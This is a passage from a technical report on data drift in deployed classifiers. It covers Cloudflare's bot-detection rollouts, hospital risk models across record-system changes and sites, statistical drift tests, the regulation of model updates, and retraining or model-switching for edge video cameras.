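Their method, GATE, groups features that rise and fall together and averages the z-scores within each group, so that one odd feature does not trigger an alert. It then measures how far the day's results are from the most similar earlier days that had no failure. They tested it on two Instagram datasets, with the alert threshold set to catch 90% of the bad days. The share of alerts that were correct was on average 2.1 times as high as with an existing method, though the exact ratio is uncertain because each dataset covered only about a month. The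 groups also helped engineers find causes. In one case, they had spent several days looking for why a model had got worse, and the most abnormal group turned out to be mostly audio features.

A model with about 60 features needs less than this. Shankar and colleagues suggest that a simple, fast check may be preferable when there are few features. They also warn that blocking too often leaves a stale model in use.

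Staged distribution has a similar drawback. Suppose a new feature file goes to four groups of machines in turn, with five minutes of monitoring after each. The last group receives the file 15 minutes late, when three newer files are already being distributed. During those 15 minutes, a new kind of bot may get through on the machines still waiting for the file. Cloudflare's settings normally reach 90% of its servers within seconds, and the company valued that speed for responding to attackers. After the outage, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary". For the feature file, a delay of minutes seems small compared with three hours of failure, and the first two checks in the table add almost no delay.

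### What Cloudflare has changed

On 5 December 2025, another setting, which Cloudflare had sent out all at once, cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Two weeks later the company published its plan, and it finished the work in 2026. A new system called Snapstone now releases settings and data files gradually, monitors the effect and reverses the change automatically if something goes wrong. If a proxy can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one (failing stale). If it has no old file, it lets the traffic through (failing open). Cloudflare expects that the same bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

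Failing open suits a shop that would rather admit some bots than turn away customers, but it is riskier for a login page under attack. Refusing unreadable files also doesn't protect against a readable file with wrong contents. That protection depends on the gradual release and on a new engineering rule that services must validate what they receive from other systems. AI reviewers check every code change against such rules.

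Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, while the programme was still under way. A change to how it manages IP addresses that customers bring with them made some of those customers' services unreachable (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

Cloudflare has also changed the model. In November 2025 its bot models were fixed and released months or years apart, so a few hours of bad files were unlikely to reach a training run. Pope, in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, describes a replacement that retrains continuously on live traffic, which makes corrupted inputs more dangerous. Cloudflare first runs each new version in shadow mode beside the current one and compares signals such as how often visitors solve the tests meant to stop bots. It then releases the new version gradually and can roll the release back.

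If the live inputs are corrupted, though, a version trained on them may score higher in the shadow run, as the retrained model did in the failed join example. To detect this, Cloudflare would also have to score both versions on a reference set stored before the fault.

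## Hospital classifiers moved to new sites and record systems

Cloudflare could repair its bot detector's inputs because an earlier, correct file still existed. When a hospital replaces its record system, nobody has made a mistake, but the old inputs are permanently gone, so a classifier trained on the old records has to work with the new ones. A similar problem arises when a hospital group installs a classifier at another site.

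Hospitals supply some of the best measurements of how a fixed model performs on new data, because their records are dated and include what happened to each patient. Researchers can train a model on some years or sites and test it on others. Most of the models in this section estimate a risk, such as the probability that a patient will die in hospital. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the tests of hosted models. For a model that predicts death, AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor.

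### A new record system in Boston

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston changed the record system in its intensive care units. Nearly every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. The public version of these records hides the dates to protect patients, so most researchers trained and tested their models on a random mixture of years.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the year of care for 21,877 stays between 2001 and 2012. Their models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days. In one set of tests, they retrained every model each year on all earlier records and scored it on the following year.

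Even with retraining, the AUROC of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by up to 0.29 for predicting deaths and 0.10 for predicting long stays. The new records used the column for code 220045 and left the column for code 211 empty. The column for code 220045 had always been empty in the training data, so the model had learned nothing from it. Most models did not recover quickly. One neural network began to recover after about two years of new records.

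The remedy was to regroup the inputs. Using clinical expertise, the researchers sorted the 181 codes into 68 quantities, converted them to common units and averaged them. Codes 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate", and three kinds of glucose test became one. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC for predicting deaths, measured from the first test year:

| Model | Original codes | Regrouped codes |
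|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Automatic methods did less well than the manual grouping. Matching codes by their text descriptions helped only two of the four models, and a standard statistical compression of the inputs did worse than the original codes. The manual grouping fits only this hospital's codes, so another hospital would need its own.

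Nestor and colleagues call the change concept drift. Under the definitions used here, it was mainly a change in how the hospital recorded its patients, since a heart rate of 120 meant the same thing under either code. Repairing the inputs worked here too, although this was not strictly data corruption because the new system was not faulty.

The usual test, which mixes the years at random, had hidden the problem. On the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 in that test but averaged 0.76 when the years were kept in order. With regrouped codes, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

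### Testing for drift before the outcomes arrive

An engineer can spot an empty column without statistics, but subtler changes are harder to notice, and hospitals often get the correct labels late. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes measures of drift as stand-ins for performance when labels are missing. The common methods all compare a reference sample with a recent one.

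Suppose a hospital compares the ages of 1,000 patients from the year in which it tested its model with the ages of 1,000 recent patients:

| Age | Reference | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 20% | 15% |
| 45 to 64 | 30% | 25% |
| 65 to 79 | 30% | 32% |
| 80 and over | 20% | 28% |

**The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic** is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over all z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

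Here F(z) is the share of patients whose value is at most z. In the example, 50% of the reference patients and 40% of the recent ones are under 65, a gap of 10 points. If no other age gives a larger gap, Z is 0.10. For two samples of 1,000 from the same population, the largest gap exceeds about 6.1 points only 5% of the time, so the test reports drift. With 200 patients in each sample, the limit is 13.6 points, and the test would not report drift for the same gap.

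**The population stability index (PSI)** divides the values into bands and adds up one term for each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The four age bands contribute 0.014, 0.009, 0.001 and 0.027, so the PSI is about 0.05. By a convention from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The change is therefore minor by the PSI but significant by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. These results are compatible because the PSI measures the size of a change, while the test measures whether chance could explain it.

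Chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 when there are ten bands, a large reference sample and only 100 recent patients. The formula is also undefined when a band is empty in one of the samples, as every band for code 211 was after Boston's switch. Analysts usually add a small constant to the empty band, but the result then depends on the constant they choose.

Testing many features raises the number of false alarms, as with Meta's 20,000. The Bonferroni correction reduces them by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 91 features, this raises the limit in the example from 6.1 to about 9.1 points.

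**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares whole patients, so it can also reveal changes in how features combine. It needs a similarity score for each pair of patients, usually exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between their feature values and σ sets the scale. The score is 1 for identical patients and close to 0 for very different ones. The statistic is then

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

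If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. The analyst checks whether 0.12 is large by shuffling the patients between the two samples many times, as in the log-probability test for hosted models. The method is slow on large samples because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size.

A domain classifier is a second model trained to tell old data from new. The analyst labels the reference cases 0 and the recent ones 1, trains the model on half of them and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the accuracy should be about 50%. A result of 54% on 1,000 held-out cases suggests a change, because chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The classifier also identifies the recent cases that look least like the old ones.

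**Tests on the model's own outputs** compare the classifier's predictions instead of its inputs. The analyst applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the probabilities that the deployed classifier gives each class, or counts how often it predicts each class. Lipton and colleagues proved that under label shift, where only the class frequencies can change, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the class frequencies do, provided the classifier's confusion matrix can be inverted.

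Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on two sets of small images, which they altered by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class. The table shows the share of these changes that each test detected:

| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on each pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
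| MMD on all pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Predicted probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The classifier's predicted probabilities worked best overall for detecting changes, even those that were not label shift. An operator can therefore use an existing classifier to detect drift without training anything new. But even with 10,000 images, the best test missed about a fifth of the changes.

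A hospital that tests a model for drift every day raises its chance of a false alarm with each test. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated 81 tests on a growing sample whose underlying average never changed. At a 5% level, at least one test raised a false alarm 23% of the time. With 81 independent samples, the figure would be 98.4%. They recommend change point models, which try every possible date for the change, select the one with the strongest evidence, and raise the threshold as data accumulate. This keeps the risk of a false alarm constant at each step and lets the user set the average number of cases between false alarms.

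### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied these methods to the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model was a neural network with 91 inputs, such as laboratory results and admission details. Every 24 hours, it predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on records from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on later ones. The test replayed old records, so no doctor acted on the predictions.

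They use "data drift" only for gradual change over time and "data shift" for any difference between training and deployment. Both count as data drift in this report. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "temporal drift" from "setting drift" by cause, but uses "data drift" only when the model underperforms.

To choose a detector, Subasri and colleagues added artificial changes to the data and compared several methods. The best combined two of those above, applying MMD to the model's own output probabilities. It needed no information about which patients had died. They then tried it on changes that had really occurred:

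| Change | Detected? | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes | −0.05 for patients aged 65 or over |
| From academic to community hospitals | No | Model transferred well |
| More sensitive troponin test (heart damage) | No | Not reported |
| Number of BNP tests (heart failure) | Yes | −0.26 for nervous system diseases |
| Number of D-dimer tests (blood clots) | Yes | −0.16 for digestive diseases |
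| Pandemic | Only in April 2020 | Gradual updating helped |

The difference between the hospital types mattered in only one direction. The researchers suggest that it may reflect the larger number of nursing home patients in community hospitals, or differences between city and suburb. For younger patients, moving the model from community to academic hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.07 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many alarms are correct, by 0.26.

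In the laboratory results, a change in how often doctors ordered a test registered as drift, but a new test method did not. Doctors order a test when they suspect something, so a model can learn from the order as well as from the result. If ordering habits change, the model's inputs change even when the patients are the same.

Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no significant shift. A window covering the last 14 days, moved forward daily, did show one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Short windows can catch brief changes that a long period averages away, but they need many tests. Over the 18-month simulation, daily tests at a 1% significance level would flag about five days even if nothing had changed.

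### What transfer learning and updating gained

The researchers tried two responses. For moves between sites, they used transfer learning. They started with a model trained on several hospitals and trained it further on records from one of them, updating only the last layer.

Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, while training only on community data raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals. The standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.04, so these options are hard to rank. Further training on data from hospitals of the same type improved results everywhere except at one academic hospital, where the best model was trained without another's records. Those two hospitals differed most in their share of a group, mainly palliative care patients, for whom the model's predictions were least accurate.

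The more community records the researchers added to the further training, the worse the model did at academic hospitals. In the four-way comparison, the model learned but lost retention, so a hospital group may need to keep separate versions.

To handle changes over time, the researchers updated the model whenever the detector found drift, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings were 1,000 patient encounters per test, a p-value threshold of 0.01, updates every 120 days and training data from the previous 60 days, which allowed for the delay in obtaining outcomes. Training for longer made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients and overfit the recent ones.

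Subasri and colleagues report that updating improved AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with a locked model, which is never updated. That gain is implausibly large, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and the locked model would therefore have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the diagnosis groups with reported results. The study supports drift-triggered updating, but the 0.44 figure is not a reliable guide to how much improvement to expect. The simulation also ran until the last day of the data, so the researchers had no later patients on whom to confirm their chosen settings.

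### Harmless alarms and missed failures

A statistically significant shift in the inputs need not reduce a classifier's performance. With 100,000 patients in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flags a gap of less than one percentage point between the cumulative age distributions. A larger shift can also be harmless if it affects only cases that the model classifies reliably. If a classifier labels patients with a risk above 20% as high-risk, an increase in patients with a 2% risk changes the inputs but causes few new errors.

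Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects on a turntable, using angles from 0 to 175 degrees, and tested it on the remaining angles. Their drift tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. In *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) argue that methods that monitor only the inputs produce many such false alarms and lead to needless retraining. They use "model drift" to mean a change in a model's expected error; a rise in that error is performance decay. Detectors that monitor the error rate avoid these false alarms but need labels.

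In 2016, new international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. This changed the correct label for some patients without changing their measurements. Such a change is called concept drift, and no test on the inputs or on a fixed model's outputs could have detected it. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026), models trained on the old definition perform erratically when judged by the new one.

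A harmful change can also be too small to detect. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, trained an image classifier without cats, then added cats to its inputs and compared its confidence in its chosen labels before and after. The distribution of confidence scores barely changed when cats made up 4% of the images, and the test detected drift only when they made up at least 7%. In a hospital, a 4% share would mean that 40 of every 1,000 patients had a disease absent from the model's training data.

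Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied data drift and classifier performance using 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto. The average AUROC of their classifier, which looked for 14 findings, stayed almost flat when COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined the images with the classifier's outputs did detect drift, though with a delay. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the steady AUROC is little evidence of how well the classifier handled the new disease.

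They then artificially changed the mix of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, the detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference and warned that a detector may protect some groups of patients better than others. With 500 images, the detector did not find a significant increase in male patients, even when the increase was 50%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

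### Why accuracy needs labels or an assumption

Calculating a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data requires an assumption about how the data changed. Two hospitals could run the same model on identical patient data, with every prediction correct at one and wrong at the other. Any formula that uses only the model's inputs and outputs would return the same accuracy for both hospitals, so it would be wrong for at least one.

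An assumption rules out some of the possibilities. Suppose that a model flags 75% of patients who later die and 5% of those who survive, and that 10% of patients die. It then flags 7.5% + 4.5% = 12% of all patients and is right about 93% of them. One month it flags 19%. There are at least two explanations:

- If only the death rate has changed (label shift), it must have doubled to 20%, because 0.75 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 19%. Accuracy is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.95 × 80% = 91%.
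- If the death rate is still 10% and a new laboratory machine makes healthy patients look ill, the model now flags 12.8% of survivors. Accuracy is then 86%.

The hospital sees 19% either way. Labels would show which explanation is right, and drift tests can help choose which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model on those. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the examples this way gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy on new data. The method can still mislead if the errors are among cases that resemble the old data, as they would be after a change in the definition of a disease.

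Drift tests are useful even when a hospital labels a sample every month. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that always checks 90 men and 10 women because that was once its mix of patients. Suppose the model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, so the sample's error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital now treats nine women for every man, the true rate is 18.8%, but the sample's rate is still 9.2%. A drift test on the patients' sex would show that the sample needs changing.

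An alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels or check the pipeline before retraining. If the model may be unsafe in the meantime, the hospital can switch it off. One hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 after the pattern of alerts changed, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

### Retraining on records that the model has altered

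Even with new labels, retraining can make a medical model worse, because a model that works changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that 1,000 patients share a pattern of symptoms and that 300 of them would die without extra treatment. The model flags them, doctors treat them, and only 150 die. The records now show a 15% death rate for this pattern, so a model retrained on them will predict a risk of about 15%. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 20%, the alerts stop, doctors no longer give the extra treatment, and the death rate can return to 30%.

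In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this feedback with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model's advice and how well the treatment worked. In each test they set the model to flag 90% of the patients who would die, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged.

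| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model for deaths after doctors have used it | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining |
| Build a model for deaths after doctors have used one for kidney injury | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Use both models at once | Each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second scenario, a hospital can spoil the training data for a model it has not built yet. One of the researchers calls this "a model-eat-model world" in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. The size of the effect in real hospitals is uncertain because it depends on how often doctors follow the advice and how much the treatment helps, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulation covered only intensive care records and yes-or-no predictions.

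This feedback also undermines the four-way comparison. In the example above, the old model's warnings look like false alarms because the treatment worked. The retrained model scores better on the new data because it predicts a 15% risk and 15% of the patients die. An operator who trusted the right-hand column would install the worse model.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They recommend simulating the planned updates at each hospital before using a model there, and recording when a prediction influenced care. With that record, an engineer can add the treatment to the inputs and estimate the risk for a patient who does not receive it, provided some similar patients went untreated. Most of the proposed remedies are impossible without the record. No doctor had acted on the Toronto researchers' model, so its predictions had not influenced care in their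 data. The gains they measured from updating may therefore be larger than a hospital using the model would see.

### Which updates need new approval

Because retraining changes a medical device, regulators have had to decide when the new version needs a fresh review.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency authorises the changes as part of the first marketing application, which suits devices that makers expect to evolve (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

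A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release a covered update without a new application. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance applies to all three of the FDA's main routes to market for devices. It also sets out labelling and quality duties and the changes that still need a new submission.

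A manufacturer could write a drift-triggered scheme like Toronto's into such a plan by specifying the detector, its threshold, the training window and the score each new version must reach on a reference set. A new record system with unknown codes or a new definition of a disease would be harder to plan for. Testing each update on recent outcomes would also fail to detect the feedback that Vaid and colleagues simulated, because treatment has already altered those outcomes.

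The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The European Commission has announced guidelines on how to apply this rule.

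An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those uses include triaging emergency patients. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties now begin in August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, so the response to drift in an older hospital classifier could determine whether the Act's high-risk rules apply to it.

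## Video cameras served from the network edge: retraining or switching models

The Toronto researchers got their best results by updating their hospital model every 120 days. Some systems for video cameras check every 30 seconds whether a camera needs a different model, because a camera on a car can encounter a new kind of scene within minutes. People can't label new data that quickly, and retraining competes with prediction for the same processors.

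### Why cameras drift constantly

*Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes edge servers that each handle tens of cameras, such as all those in one building, with a small model for each camera. Light, weather, crowds and viewing angles keep changing what the cameras see. These changes are mostly covariate shift, although Cai and colleagues call a change in how objects look "concept drift". A change in the mix of cars, bicycles and pedestrians during the day is label shift.

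Small models lose the most accuracy to drift because they can learn only a limited range of scenes. Bhardwaj and colleagues divided dashboard video from one city into ten windows of 200 seconds. Bicycles were common in the first five windows and almost absent in the sixth and seventh. A small network, ResNet18, was up to 22% more accurate with continuous retraining than without it. A larger network, ResNet101, nearly matched the retrained ResNet18 after training on only the first five windows. The early data were therefore representative enough, but the small network lacked the capacity to use them. ResNet101 is 13 times slower, however, so continuous retraining partly substitutes for computing power.

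The labels come from a "teacher", a large model that is too slow for live video but can label a small sample of frames. This nearly eliminates the label delay that hospitals face, but the labels include any mistakes the teacher makes. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the teacher's labels with human ones on a subset of their data and found them very similar. If the teacher also mislabels foggy frames, the small model will learn those errors, and a test against the teacher's labels will not reveal them.

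### Sharing processors between retraining and prediction

Edge servers run these models on graphics processors (GPUs). When retraining takes GPU time away from predictions, the server has to skip frames and accuracy falls. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two cameras, three GPUs and a 120-second window. One GPU-second is one GPU working for one second.

| Camera | Accuracy now | After thorough retraining | After cheap retraining |
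|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 75%, for 85 GPU-seconds | 70%, for 65 GPU-seconds |
| B | 50% | 90%, for 80 GPU-seconds | 85%, for 50 GPU-seconds |

An equal split gives each camera 0.75 of a GPU for retraining. Thorough retraining of A's model takes 85 / 0.75 = 113 seconds, during which its accuracy falls to 49%, and only seven seconds remain to use the new model. Over two such windows, the average accuracy of both cameras is 56%. A better plan uses the settings that need less GPU time and gives priority to B, which gains 35 points compared with five for A. This plan averages 73%, and an equal split would need about six GPUs to match it.

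Ekya searches for such a plan at the start of each window:

1. It tries out promising retraining settings on a small part of the new data for a few passes, and extrapolates the accuracy that full retraining would reach. The median error of these estimates was 5.8%.
2. It gives every retraining and prediction job an equal share of the GPUs.
3. It moves a small share, such as a tenth of a GPU, from one job to another and picks the best settings for the new split. If the estimated accuracy, averaged over the whole window, goes up, it keeps the change.
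4. It repeats this for all jobs, skips retraining that would not raise the average, and rejects plans that let accuracy fall below a set minimum at any moment.

For ten cameras and eight GPUs, the search took 9.4 seconds of a 200-second window.

Ekya's accuracy was up to 29% higher than that of a baseline that always used the same retraining settings and the same split of GPU resources between retraining and inference. With an accuracy target of 75%, two GPUs could serve eight cameras under Ekya and two to four under the baseline. In a simulation built from logged runs, Ekya with four GPUs did better than the baseline with 16.

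These gains depend on hardware that many edge sites lack. The team ran its tests on data-centre GPUs rented from Amazon. *DaCapo* (2024), which addresses vehicles and other machines with little computing power, notes that Ekya and its successor RECL need mid-size to cloud-scale servers.

### Looking for an earlier model first

Even a good plan leaves a camera with a poor model until retraining finishes. Yet many scenes have occurred before. A car returns to a street it drove last week, or another car in the fleet has already been there. In *RECL* (Khani, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2023), a team that includes several of Ekya's designers keeps the models trained for all cameras in one shared store. Every 30 seconds, each camera sends a few frames to a server, which does the following:

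1. A small selector network looks at the frames and scores every stored model by how well it should do on them.
2. The teacher labels the frames.
3. The server tests the ten models with the highest scores, along with the camera's present model and the one most recently retrained for it.
4. It sends the camera whichever model is most accurate on the labelled frames.
5. It then retrains that model on the new frames. Each second or so of GPU time goes to the camera whose accuracy is rising fastest.

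This approach switches models first and then retrains. The test in the third step also guards against bad updates, because a stored model replaces the one in use only if it performs better on current data.

The Ekya team had tried reuse and found it worse than retraining. They stored a few tens of models and chose the one whose training data had the most similar mix of classes to the current video. This gave an average accuracy of 72%, compared with 78% for Ekya, because two streets with the same share of cars can differ in lighting and camera angle. RECL's selector learns which model suits which image, and the test on labelled frames catches many of its mistakes. The two results suggest that the success of reuse depends on how well the model is selected.

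Khani and colleagues tested RECL on 71 hours of driving videos from North America. They never played the same video twice, since repeats would have favored a system that reuses models. The baselines were Ekya, AMS, which retrains models in turn, and ODIN, which picks stored models by the similarity of their training images. Object detection was scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and reflects both missed objects and false detections. RECL raised this score by up to 9.0% over the best baseline and classification accuracy by up to 7.4%. The baselines needed at least 3.2 times as much computing power to match it. RECL's average time to reach a given accuracy was also up to about 90 seconds shorter than Ekya's.

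Khani and colleagues compared continuous retraining with an ideal form of reuse in an example where a car enters a tunnel. Ideal reuse always finds the best stored model at once, so it is a best case for RECL. The first frames from the tunnel reached the server 20 seconds after the car entered. Ideal reuse then switched models immediately, while retraining took another 60 to 80 seconds to recover.

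*Responsive DNN Adaptation for Video Analytics against Environment Shift* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shortens the delay by keeping models for frequent scenes on the mobile device and fetching others from the cloud before the device needs them. This raised accuracy during adaptation by up to 6.8% and cut the response delay by a factor of up to 35.5.

### How long a change must last for retraining to pay

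Suppose the light changes and one camera's accuracy falls to 70%. Retraining takes 80 seconds, during which accuracy is 60% because predictions get less GPU time, and then accuracy rises to 85%. A stored model from a similar evening is available immediately and reaches 78%. These figures are invented but similar in magnitude to those in the experiments.

If T is the number of seconds until the next change, retraining beats the old model when the later gain exceeds the earlier loss:

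15 × (T − 80) > 10 × 80, so T must be more than 133 seconds.

Against the stored model, retraining gains less and loses more:

7 × (T − 80) > 18 × 80, so T must be more than 286 seconds.

The server can also switch to the stored model first and then retrain it. Accuracy is then 68% during retraining and 85% afterwards, which beats using the stored model alone if T is more than 194 seconds. The table shows the average accuracy until the next change:

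| Response | 100 seconds | 200 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Retrain the old model | 65.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| Switch to the stored model | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Switch, then retrain | 71.4% | 78.2% | 82.7% | 84.6% |

Retraining is worse than doing nothing when a change lasts 100 seconds. When a change lasts an hour, the stored model adds only 0.2 points over retraining alone. According to Khani and colleagues, traffic-light cameras mostly need an update only every few hours, when light or weather changes. Storing old models is therefore most useful for moving cameras, or for servers with so many cameras that each waits a long time for its turn.

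The calculation leaves out one benefit of retraining, storing the new model for the next similar evening. It also treats T as known, but in practice the operator has to guess it from past changes.

Cai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They designed an algorithm that divides an edge server between retraining and prediction, and proved that it has a better worst-case guarantee than using the server only for prediction, provided the drift lasts long enough. They assume that every past round of retraining helps equally with the present data, which fits gradual drift better than the changes a car's camera sees as the car goes in and out of tunnels.

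### Adapting by cause when there are no labels

A phone app usually has no teacher model nearby, and its users do not label their photographs. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for this situation that tries to find out why a model is failing before changing it. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a later version at a conference, but the figures here come from the 2023 text.

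Each phone flags an image when the model's confidence in its answer is below 0.9. It sends the flag to the cloud with the time, its location, its identifier and the model version, and the cloud adds the local weather. Single flags are unreliable. On a half-and-half mixture of normal and altered images, the flags had an F1 score of at most 0.73. Nazar therefore looks for patterns across many devices, as in this small log from the paper:

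| Device | Weather | Place | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Clear | Helsinki | No |
| 21 | Clear | New York | No |
| 21 | Clear | New York | Yes |
| 21 | Snow | New York | Yes |
| 42 | Snow | Helsinki | Yes |

Both snow images were flagged but only one of the three clear ones, so a flag is three times as likely in snow. New York might also be a cause, with two flags in three images compared with one in two for Helsinki, a ratio of 1.33. To test this, Nazar sets the flags on the snow images to "no" and counts again. Only one New York image in three still has a flag, which is below the system's minimum of 51%, so Nazar drops New York and keeps snow. Without such checks for overlapping causes, accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 9.7% and the phones had to store many more versions.

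Phones also upload a sample of their images, 1% by default. Nazar uses those taken in snow to adjust a copy of the model so that its predictions on them become more confident. Nazar changes only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. In ResNet50 these layers take up 0.4 MB of the model's 92 MB, so an update is small enough to send to many phones.

Hao and colleagues compared three approaches on animal photographs to which they had applied 16 kinds of artificial change, such as fog and blur, plus unaltered ones:

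| Approach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7% |
| One model adapted to all images | 42.4% |
| One model for each cause | 61.5% |

In this test the system knew the true cause of each change. In a fuller test on photographs taken from cars in European cities, Nazar had to find the causes itself, and its average accuracy was still 10.1% to 19.4% higher than a single adapted model's. Software added the changes to the images in both tests, but in the second, real weather records from 2020 determined which images received rain, snow or fog. The paper presents the single adapted model as Ekya's approach. However, Ekya trains on labels from a teacher model and this baseline had none, so the test does not show that Nazar would beat Ekya.

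Adapting to each cause separately also leaves fewer images for each adaptation. When each location had only a few common animal species, Nazar did no better than the single model because its versions overfitted to a narrow set of images. Doubling the time between adaptations doubled the number of images in each and put Nazar ahead again by 0.9%. Nazar took 49.5 minutes on average from the start of the analysis to a finished new version, which is fast enough for a snowy day but too slow for a camera passing through a tunnel.

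Nazar can only identify causes that the log records. If one maker's lenses blur the picture and the log does not include the lens maker, Nazar may attribute the blur to a phone model or a city and adapt the classifier to it. An engineer still has to check the causes Nazar finds, because a faulty lens is data corruption and needs replacing.

### Retraining in the cloud or at the edge

Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated what it would take to retrain in the cloud over a 4G connection. For each camera, the site would upload 160 megabits of training frames and download a 398-megabit ResNet18 model in every 400-second window. With eight cameras, the transfers alone take 432 seconds, so the new models arrive after the window has ended. To match Ekya's accuracy, the site would need five to ten times the upload capacity and two to four times the download capacity, even if retraining in the cloud took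 no time.

By the same figures, retraining in the cloud is better for a single camera. The transfers take about 54 seconds, and the retraining takes no GPU time from the camera's predictions. In the example above, if the cloud returned the new model after 80 seconds, accuracy would stay at 70% during the wait instead of 60%. Smaller models also shorten the transfers. MobileNetV2, the classifier in RECL's tests, has 3.5 million parameters, or 112 megabits at 32 bits each. With a model that size, eight cameras could send their frames and receive new models in about 300 seconds. RECL retrains in the cloud and runs only the predictions on the devices.

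Nan, Jiang and Li (2023), in *Large-scale Video Analytics*, divide the work between edge servers and the cloud. Their system allocates processors and bandwidth to the cameras where those resources should raise accuracy most, and it achieved a mean average precision up to 28.6 points higher than alternative designs did.

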